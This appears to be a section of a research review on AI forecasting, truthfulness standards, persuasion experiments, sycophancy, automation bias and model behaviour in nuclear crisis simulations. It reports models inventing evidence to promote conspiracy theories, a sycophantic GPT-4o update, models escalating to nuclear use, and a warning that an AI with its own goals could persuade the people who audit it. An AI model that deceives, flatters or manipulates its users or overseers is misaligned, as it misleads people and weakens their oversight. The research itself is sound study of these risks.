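Forecasters have a mixed record on AI itself. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, concluded that most earlier attempts had not been very effective, perhaps because their target was "machine intelligence" in general, which nobody could measure. They mention an exception from 1995, when the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. The line reached the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the year a computer beat him.

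The Forecasting Research Institute used the same method to forecast that AI would match superforecasters around late 2026. It extended a trend in a well-defined score, and the announcement came a few months early but well within the stated range.

Forecasts of human-level AI have changed a lot. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Businesses would need time to adopt the machines, but the 69 years between 2047 and 2116 seems too long for adoption alone to explain, which suggests that the answers depend heavily on how researchers word the question.

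Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI, and Sarma and colleagues find some reassurance in this. The shared shift may be weaker evidence than they think, because a single surprise can move every method at once, and ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, in November 2022. A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so if the estimates keep moving earlier, the forecasters were probably too slow to accept that progress was fast. But nobody can score these forecasts until human-level AI arrives or the dates pass.

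Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several possible futures and to decide in advance what would make them change their plans. Their proposed triggers include an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and AI systems automating more than half of AI research. DuPont's 1975 promise set a similar trigger. Sarma and colleagues also relied on AI for their own report. Language models wrote most of the first draft under the researchers' direction, and the researchers checked and revised it.

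### Does forecasting research speed up AI?

Forecasting research could easily have the capabilities externalities that worried Hendrycks and Mazeika. To forecast well, a system has to find evidence, reason about causes and weigh probabilities, and these skills are useful for other tasks, including dangerous ones. If researchers can't improve forecasting without also improving performance on those tasks, the objection implies that they should stop.

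Results since 2022 confirm that forecasting ability and general capability are closely related. Dai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between a model's CruxBench score and a general index of AI capability, although with only eight models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1. The correlation doesn't show which caused which. Most of the improvement in forecasting seems to have come from companies building larger general-purpose models for other reasons, as the Hindustan Times article describes. There is little sign that Autocast or the projects that followed it made those models much more capable.

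This weakens both the objection and the case for the research. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised forecasters. If so, a safety researcher who builds a better forecasting system mostly makes it available a few months sooner than it would have been otherwise. The start-ups have their own reasons to continue. Hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy, and one of Preseen's founders worries that Russia or China may have better systems.

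People in a race can excuse almost anything by arguing that their stopping would make no difference, and safety researchers could make the same argument here. It would be safer for them to do the work that neither hedge funds nor general progress will do. They could test forecasts independently, collect records of small AI accidents to score forecasts against, and find out which decisions officials would change and at what probabilities. None of this work makes a model more capable. The intelligence agencies' market failed more because no one had established which decisions its forecasts would change than because the forecasts were inaccurate.

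## Truthful AI and experiments on AI persuasion

An accurate forecast is useful only if somebody believes it. A ten-minute conversation with an AI system can change what people believe, and researchers have used such conversations both to correct false beliefs and to create them. Leaders who use AI systems should end up better informed if the systems persuade people of truths more easily than of falsehoods. If the systems are equally persuasive either way, what leaders believe will depend on who instructs the systems and why. One response is to hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness.

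### Lies, honesty and negligent falsehoods

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed such a standard. They worried less about the random mistakes of early language models than about systems that choose their words for the effect on the listener. If a developer trains a sales system on whether customers buy, it will learn to say whatever leads to a sale. It could tell a different lie to each of a million people. It could also lie only to those who know least about a subject and tell experts the truth, so the people best able to expose the lie would never hear it.

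"Truthful AI" calls a false statement a lie if the system has selected it for the speaker's benefit with little or no regard for truth. The system doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. Human laws against lying often depend on intention, which is hard to establish for a machine.

Evans and colleagues doubted that it would be enough to require AI systems to be honest, that is, to assert only what they believe. To enforce that rule, outsiders would have to find out what a system believes, and a developer could build one too opaque to examine. A complex system might also resemble a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats what her colleagues know to be false. And if training rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood, the system may learn to believe the falsehood. A truthfulness rule avoids these problems because an evaluator only has to compare the system's statements with the facts.

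No system is always right, so the proposed standard covers only negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could have recognised as such. Suppose an AI adviser falsely tells a minister that a new model has passed its safety tests. The statement is negligent if the adviser had the failed results in front of it, regardless of why it made the statement, but not if somebody had given it a convincing forgery. Even a statement that is more than 50% likely to be true can violate the standard if the system expresses it with too much confidence.

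The rule is deliberately narrow. A system can follow it and still stay silent, or mislead people by choosing which true facts to share. Evans and colleagues also wanted systems to avoid misleading people, but thought "misleading" was too vague a term to enforce. As a partial remedy, they suggested that users ask a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would find the last answer misleading. If the third party would, a truthful system couldn't simply say no.

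### Who decides what is false

Under the proposal, certification bodies would assess whether AI systems are reliably truthful, and adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements. Governments could require this by law, or companies could set up the bodies themselves. *Artificial Influence* (2023) considers truthfulness a more desirable rule than honesty but less feasible, because people will find it harder to check AI systems' statements as the systems become more powerful.

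Whoever runs these bodies would have great power over what people hear. Evans and colleagues warn that a government could capture the bodies for propaganda or censorship, or that the bodies could make a mistaken consensus permanent. The researchers therefore favour penalising only egregious untruths, letting AI systems put forward unorthodox theories, and discouraging adjudicators from relying heavily on precedent.

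These safeguards would have helped in some of the historical cases. In September 1962, an evaluator who trusted the CIA's estimate would have marked down a system for saying there were missiles in Cuba. Under the safeguards, the system could still have presented them as a serious possibility, which was reason enough to send a plane. Evaluators also can't verify many claims about AI catastrophe. They can check whether a company's model failed a test, but not whether the chance of an AI takeover is 10%.

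Measuring truthfulness has become much easier since 2021. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a language model with web search to grade the accuracy of 466,769 claims that AI systems made in political arguments. On a sample, its grades correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The grader and several of the systems it graded were OpenAI models, an overlap that a certification body would want to avoid. The grader doesn't seem to have been lenient, though, since in one study it rated more than 30% of the claims by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as inaccurate.

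In his Forethought post, Finnveden calls for independent evaluators to publish such figures and to test whether a system contradicts itself when talking to different audiences. The second test could catch a system that lies only to people who know little about the subject.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Persuasion by AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts to refute conspiracy theories had failed because the evidence was too weak or too general. They had 2,190 Americans talk to GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model could respond to each person's own reasons. According to Nieman Lab, belief fell by 20% on average, and the effect did not fade for at least two months. A 20% fall would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point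 scale, so a typical believer became less sure but still leaned towards the theory.

These figures are provisional. The study's public dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, was updated with correction files on 29 September 2026, and its abstract now lists 2,044 believers in the main analyses.

Later experiments support the basic finding. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team, concluded that chatbots succeed despite being recognisable as AI. Both results suggest that people respond to the arguments more than to any reputation machines have for neutrality. *Reducing belief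 in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to theories about events that are still developing, which is closer to the situation of a leader in a crisis.

### What makes AI persuasive

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

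Giving people plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Training a model with ten times as much computing power could be expected to make it only 1.6 points more persuasive. Yet two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the post-training of the newer one.

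The methods that raised persuasion tended to lower accuracy. The share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one. When researchers told the newer version to use facts and evidence, the share fell from 78% to 62%. They also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 replies would change somebody's mind most. Choosing replies this way made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, even though nobody had asked the models to make false claims. Finnveden had warned in 2024 that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded somebody than whether you have persuaded them of something true.

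The most persuasive combinations of model and method made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. Listeners to the most persuasive combinations therefore heard roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, but also 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7.

The falsehoods may have contributed little to the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions they tested, false claims also gave no extra advantage once the total number of claims was taken into account. If that is right, a rule against negligent falsehoods would make a persuader with a good case only slightly less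 persuasive.

Studies differ on whether AI is more persuasive than ordinary campaigning. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no evidence that a chatbot was more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models and found that they outperformed standard advertisements. Petrova (2026) describes another study in which long conversations and tailored messages worked no better than a single basic argument. Even if AI is more persuasive per conversation, a video can reach many people who would never spend nine minutes discussing policy with a chatbot.

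### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison, between AI systems and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 debaters and members of the public who took part was reliably more persuasive than the AI systems.

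The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap only slightly. The AI systems normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage in these contests seems to have come more from the volume of its arguments than from their quality.

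AI also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, though the canvassers also had to type. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. At that rate, about 1% would remain after five months, but 14% remained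 in the later study. The studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the loss comes early and a small part of the effect persists.

The effect lasted much longer in the conspiracy experiments. Perhaps people who learn that a specific claim is false have less reason to return to their old view than people who hear one side of a policy argument and soon hear the other.

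### Is the truth easier to argue for?

Finnveden uses the term "asymmetric persuasion" for the gap between how well AI can persuade people of true things and how well it can persuade them of anything at all. He wants developers to widen this gap. In 2024 he cited an evaluation in which the models of the time seemed significantly better at arguing for the truth.

How much a listener learns from being persuaded depends on the gap between how often they accept true claims and how often they accept false ones. Suppose a safety reviewer hears AI systems argue for many claims, half of them true. If the reviewer accepts 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones, half of what they accept is false, the same as if they had picked claims at random. If they accept 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, 80% of what they accept is true.

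There are plausible reasons to expect either result. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, notes that true explanations are internally consistent, while people who defend a falsehood often have to hide contradictions. But someone who ignores the truth can choose whatever argument sounds best.

The most direct test comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI system then argued either against the theory or for it. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth. The average changes in belief, on a 100-point scale, were:

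| System | Fall when it argued against the theory | Rise when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Without an instruction to be truthful, the systems were not consistently more persuasive when they argued for the truth. But very large changes of mind toward the truth were more common than those away from it. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when the AI argued for it.

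*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with questions on physics, logic and probability. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 argued against a student's answer to a question the student felt unsure about. It persuaded the student 82% of the time when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all four experiments, arguments for the right answer were more persuasive than arguments for a wrong one only when people were already very confident of their own answer.

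The evidence supports Finnveden's view that developers can give truth an advantage when AI systems argue, but not the hope that it has one naturally. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, a short instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the AI's ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its ability to refute them almost unchanged. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't do so, and often argued against the theory instead.

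OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved in much the same way without the instruction. The researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence, but it usually argued against them, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI had therefore released a model that comes close, at least on this subject, to the standard Evans and colleagues proposed, while the other developers' models followed the instruction to mislead.

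The experiment also shows the limits of a narrow standard. When the truthful version of GPT-4o did argue for a conspiracy theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, largely by presenting accurate facts without their context. Evans and colleagues left this loophole open, and fact-checkers can't close it by checking one claim at a time. A standard that binds only the large developers would leave another gap, because a small open-source model that anyone can run became at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o after the extra training described above.

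### How people resist

People are poor at noticing when an AI system misleads them. In the debate experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that it had "lied or made things up".

People are better at telling reliable advice from unreliable advice when they find out which advice was right. Jones and colleagues had students talk to an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Students who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to accept the reliable assistant's advice 67% of the time and the unreliable assistant's 21% of the time. Without this feedback, students accepted the reliable assistant's advice 38% of the time and the unreliable assistant's 48%. Leaders can get such feedback on a forecast of next month's inflation but not on an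 estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

Corrections also work. After a version of GPT-4o without safeguards had talked people into a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told the participants that the AI had misled them and had another copy rebut its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This was an easy case because the correction came immediately and the first AI could not reply.

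People were also more careful about what they would say in public. Costello and colleagues asked them to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When the AI argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for the theory, that share rose by only about 9 points, while private belief rose by more than 20. People may worry more about their reputation when they publish a claim than when they privately accept it. If leaders do the same, having to defend decisions publicly could protect them from some bad arguments.

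General distrust of AI is a less useful defence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are harder to persuade when they think the model is politically biased. But ChatGPT was arguing there for the consensus among economists, against misconceptions the participants held, so those who resisted kept a mistaken belief. Evans and colleagues had foreseen this problem. People who can't tell true statements from false ones can protect themselves only by disbelieving both.

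### From survey participants to leaders

None of these experiments tried to persuade officials or legislators. The participants were mostly paid volunteers or students, and many had no strong view on the subject. Leaders usually know more and have more at stake. In the debate experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Commitment also seems to matter. Smithsonian magazine reports that chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris and her supporters just over two points towards him, but moved Canadian and Polish voters about ten points. All these groups could still be persuaded, so knowledge and commitment probably make leaders harder to persuade but not immune.

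Changing people's attitudes may not change their decisions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask people to sign real petitions. In their second experiment, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the methods that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. A strategy based on facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst of eight at getting people to sign. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and increased signing mainly among people who already had.

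Signing a petition is quick and free, so the result may not apply to the release of an AI model. If it does, the greater danger is that an AI system will prompt an executive who already wants to release a model to go ahead, rather than change a cautious executive's mind. Better information about the risk might do little to prevent that.

Small changes of belief can still matter when a decision is close. In the first release example, the developer should hold back any model with more than about a 4.8% chance of being unsafe. A developer who puts the chance at 6% holds the model back, but would release it if somebody talked the estimate down by a little over one percentage point. Most of the effect fades within months, but that matters little if the decision is made the same afternoon and can't be undone. Participants in the conspiracy experiments started near the middle of the scale, though,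 and people who start near zero may move differently.

Leaders also seldom decide alone. In the debate experiments, 48% of people who at first opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human. Suppose a board of five opposes a release by three votes to two, so a persuader needs to win over only one opponent. If each opponent changes sides independently at these rates, an AI would succeed 86% of the time and a human 56 to 71% of the time. If each member could veto the release, as in the earlier example of the three executives, the persuader would have to win over all three opponents, and the AI would succeed only 11% of the time. Board members who discuss the matter with one another aren't independent, however, and real directors would probably be harder to persuade.

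Advisers and rivals would also argue against the AI, which nobody did in most of these experiments. The correction experiment is the closest to a situation where an official hears from an AI system and then from a sceptical adviser, and in it the second speaker won. A real adviser would first have to find the false claims among the perhaps 37 made in a single conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the debate study that if both sides use AI, much of the power passes to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

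Engineers and safety reviewers who work with AI systems every day may be the people most exposed to AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many members of the public would choose to have long, attentive conversations with a persuasive AI outside a paid survey, but such conversations are part of a reviewer's job. They also warn that an AI system with its own goals could use persuasion on the people who audit it. A reviewer could limit the length and speed of the system's replies, which in their experiments cut its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, from about 14. The reviewer could also ask someone else to check the system's claims before deciding.

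## AI systems as advisers to leaders

Leaders have to trust a good AI adviser to benefit from it, but the same trust makes them vulnerable to a bad one. Some AI safety researchers hope that trusted advisers would warn governments and companies about dangerous AI development in time to stop it. But an adviser can damage a leader's judgement even if nobody uses it to deceive, for example by agreeing too readily or by being right so often that people stop checking its advice.

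### A warning everyone hears

Goldhaber describes the most ambitious version of this hope in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*. He fears an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems faster than people can control them. He imagines a world where people everywhere trust AI advisers, and the advisers deserve that trust because they use reliable methods of finding the truth. The advisers also share enough of these methods to trust one another's reasoning. If an intelligence explosion is dangerous, they would tell everyone to avoid it, and each government would know that its rivals had received the same advice.

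That shared knowledge could matter more than the warning, because well-informed rivals may still race if neither expects the other to slow down. Suppose two countries each get a payoff of 10 if both pause and 2 if both race. A country that pauses alone gets 0, and one that races while the other pauses gets 8. If *p* is the probability that the other country pauses, the expected payoff is 10*p* from pausing and 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so a country should pause when *p* is above one half. Advisers could raise *p* above one half by convincing each government that the other had accepted the warning.

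But if racing against a country that has paused is worth 12, racing is better by 2 whatever *p* is, and shared advice doesn't change the choice. The advisers would then have to help change the payoffs, for example by designing inspections that catch a country racing in secret. Goldhaber expects them to advise on such arrangements too. He opposes building advisers to argue for a pause, because he thinks fixing the answer in advance would destroy the trust that coordination requires.

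Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* suggests that powerful AI advisers may arrive soon. As AI systems take over more research and development, anyone with a large computing budget may be able to build strong reasoning tools quickly. The hard part would then be getting people to trust the right ones. Forethought wants AI companies, governments and philanthropists to invest early, since it may matter a great deal whether these tools arrive before more dangerous capabilities.

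### Advice that agrees with the user

Sycophancy can come from the way developers train chatbots. People compare replies and choose the one they prefer, or users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The developer trains a second model to predict these ratings, then adjusts the chatbot to get higher predicted ratings. If people rate agreement even slightly above correction, the chatbot learns to agree, even if no one intended it.

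In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a trial with users had gone well, and the company released the update.

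A sycophantic adviser does most harm to somebody who thinks it is honest. Take the developer from the first release example, which should release a model only if the chance that it is unsafe is below about 4.8%. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models are unsafe, so without advice the developer releases none. An honest adviser calls 810 of the 900 safe models safe, and 20 of the 100 unsafe ones. A sycophantic adviser, serving an executive who wants to launch, calls 882 of the safe models and 80 of the unsafe ones safe:

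| | Models called safe | Unsafe models among them | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest adviser | 830 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Sycophantic adviser | 962 | 80 | 8.3% |

An executive who mistakes the sycophantic adviser for the honest one thinks the risk is 2.4% and releases all 962 models, 80 of which are unsafe. An executive who knew how sycophantic the adviser was would put the risk at 8.3% and release none of them, so the adviser would be useless but do no harm.

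Real chatbots seem less harmful than this. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided straight away. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's first leaning than against it. Yet the conversations moved people away from their first leanings, and brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations.

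Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. The most likely reason it didn't is that even its flattering replies contained facts and objections that people had missed. In tasks with a right answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations and raised confidence by 0.14, so people had some reason to feel more confident. It also raised confidence in matters of preference, where nobody could tell whether the choices had improved.

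Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot they had told to be more sycophantic. It brought participants' choices together less than the chatbot without this instruction did, but still didn't drive them apart compared with having no conversation. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that users don't want constant flattery.

Other experiments are less reassuring. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a past personal conflict with an AI model over eight rounds. Those whose model affirmed what they had done were less willing to repair the relationship than those whose model did not. The experiment compared a sycophantic model with a more critical one, so it doesn't show that people would have behaved better without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which standard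 models did not change attitudes to four divisive political issues, although models made more sycophantic sometimes did.

Sycophancy may do more harm when the user has to look for evidence against an idea. In a classic puzzle, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and have to work out the rule. Somebody who suspects "even numbers rising by two" might try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits, and feel surer, although the real rule is any three rising numbers. An assistant that keeps supplying such examples raises the user's confidence without giving information that could expose the mistake. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tests this with 557 people by comparing feedback that confirms a guess with feedback that can refute it. Conlon and Schwardmann read the evidence from this puzzle as a sign that AI use may strengthen confirmation bias.

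A leader who asks for evidence that an AI system is safe can often collect a long list of tests it has passed without ever asking for one it would fail.

### Relying on an adviser that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence for it. People have died as a result of both errors. In 2003, the automated systems of Patriot missile batteries misidentified aircraft, which contributed to two accidents and three deaths. In 1988, the combat system of the warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output and shot the plane down.

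*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether 9,000 adults in nine countries trusted AI advice too much or too little. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Many leaders probably know a little about AI, which this evidence suggests would make them especially likely to trust it too much.

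Military training may help. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the comparison group. They also followed advice nearly twice as often when the researchers described its source as extensively tested, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between tested and untested sources.

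However, the cadets were also much better at the task. During practice, they had identified 77% of aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to what guessing would achieve. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, so the comparison may partly reflect skill at recognising planes. The researchers had also randomised whether the advice was right, so the description of its source was no guide to its accuracy. The cadets responded sensibly to a claim about testing, but a false claim would have influenced them just as much.

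More accurate advisers can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose an adviser is wrong 10% of the time and its user catches half of the mistakes, so 5% of the advice causes an error. If a better adviser is wrong 1% of the time but its user catches only a tenth of the mistakes, the error rate falls to 0.9%. The user makes far fewer errors overall but is much less likely to catch any given mistake by the adviser, including one that can't be undone.

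Speed makes checking even harder. Kahn and colleagues cite press reports that American commanders in the war against Iran used an AI system called Maven to get targeting information in minutes instead of hours or days.

Over several years, users may also lose the skill they need to check the advice. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that reliable answers remove the incentive to understand why they are right. One person can safely depend on experts, but if whole professions rely on AI systems in this way, fewer people will be able to judge whether an answer is justified. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, also lists loss of skill among the risks.

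These are arguments rather than measurements. Conlon and Schwardmann cite one relevant 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues, that AI assistance can raise productivity in the short run but reduce longer-run gains. Leaders already depend on staff for most of what they know, so the greater danger may be that the staff lose these skills.

### Nuclear crises with AI models

Researchers have also tested what AI models recommend or do in a crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 war game by Rivera and colleagues in which five models each controlled eight countries through a 14-day crisis. All five were prone to sudden escalation. Lamparth and colleagues also found in 2024 that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China conflict. The models in both studies are now obsolete.

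In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A model that passes a safety test with no time limit might therefore behave quite differently in a real crisis.

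The rules help explain these results. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession was likely to lose ground, whereas concessions by both leaders ended the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Payne also gave one leader a profile with a high tolerance for risk. He points out that the models behaved very differently under the same rules, so the rules can't explain those differences. But they could explain why all three models escalated so much.

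The models were also playing leaders instead of advising them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, is the closest test of advice. It asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. It varied the country in the scenario and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended threatening to use them 8 to 22% of the time.

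Even a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would have about a 28% chance of using them at least once over 16 turns, the average length of Payne's games. GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, used them in 64% of its games in Payne's study, so repetition explains only part of the gap. The studies differ in too many other ways to show whether models are more restrained as advisers.

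The models' inconsistency may be a more immediate problem for a leader. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. Consistency doesn't make a model safe, though, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often.

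Neither study measured what a human would do with the advice. Staff might discard a reckless recommendation, or a tired leader might accept it because it was fluently argued. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers to the same questions, so it isn't known whether the models recommend more nuclear threats than officials would. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but AI systems could still draft the options those humans see.

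### Optimising for what seems convincing

One of Forethought's two main worries is "epistemic misalignment", in which a powerful tool steers people away from the truth in ways they can't detect. To improve a tool, developers need a way to measure how good its answers are. They can eventually check most forecasts against what happened, but they can't score a philosophical argument or a plan for the next thirty years that way. They may instead use people's opinions of the answers, and so reward the tool for being convincing.

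This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Suppose an answer's score is its real quality plus its surface appeal, which vary independently, and quality has a standard deviation of 1 point. If judges can check the answers well, appeal might have a standard deviation of only 0.5. The best-scoring of 100 answers will then be about 2.8 points above average, of which 2.2 are real quality. If judges can hardly check the answers, appeal might have a standard deviation of 3. The winner will then score even higher, about 7.9 points above average, but only 0.8 of those points will be real quality.

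Developers could have AI systems judge instead, but errors in the first judges might grow as each generation trains the next. Forethought thinks the danger is greatest in conceptual research, where an explanation can satisfy people without clarifying anything. Long-range forecasts have a similar weakness, so an adviser could earn a leader's trust with accurate answers about inflation and elections, then give unreliable estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

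### Trust in the wrong tool

Forethought's other main worry is "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others use. A mediocre adviser that arrives early could therefore keep its position after better ones appear, especially if its developer has a commercial reason to make it praise itself and disparage rivals. An organisation with a political agenda could do the same deliberately. Once officials ask the adviser which other sources to believe, its answers can influence whether they hear the case for replacing it.

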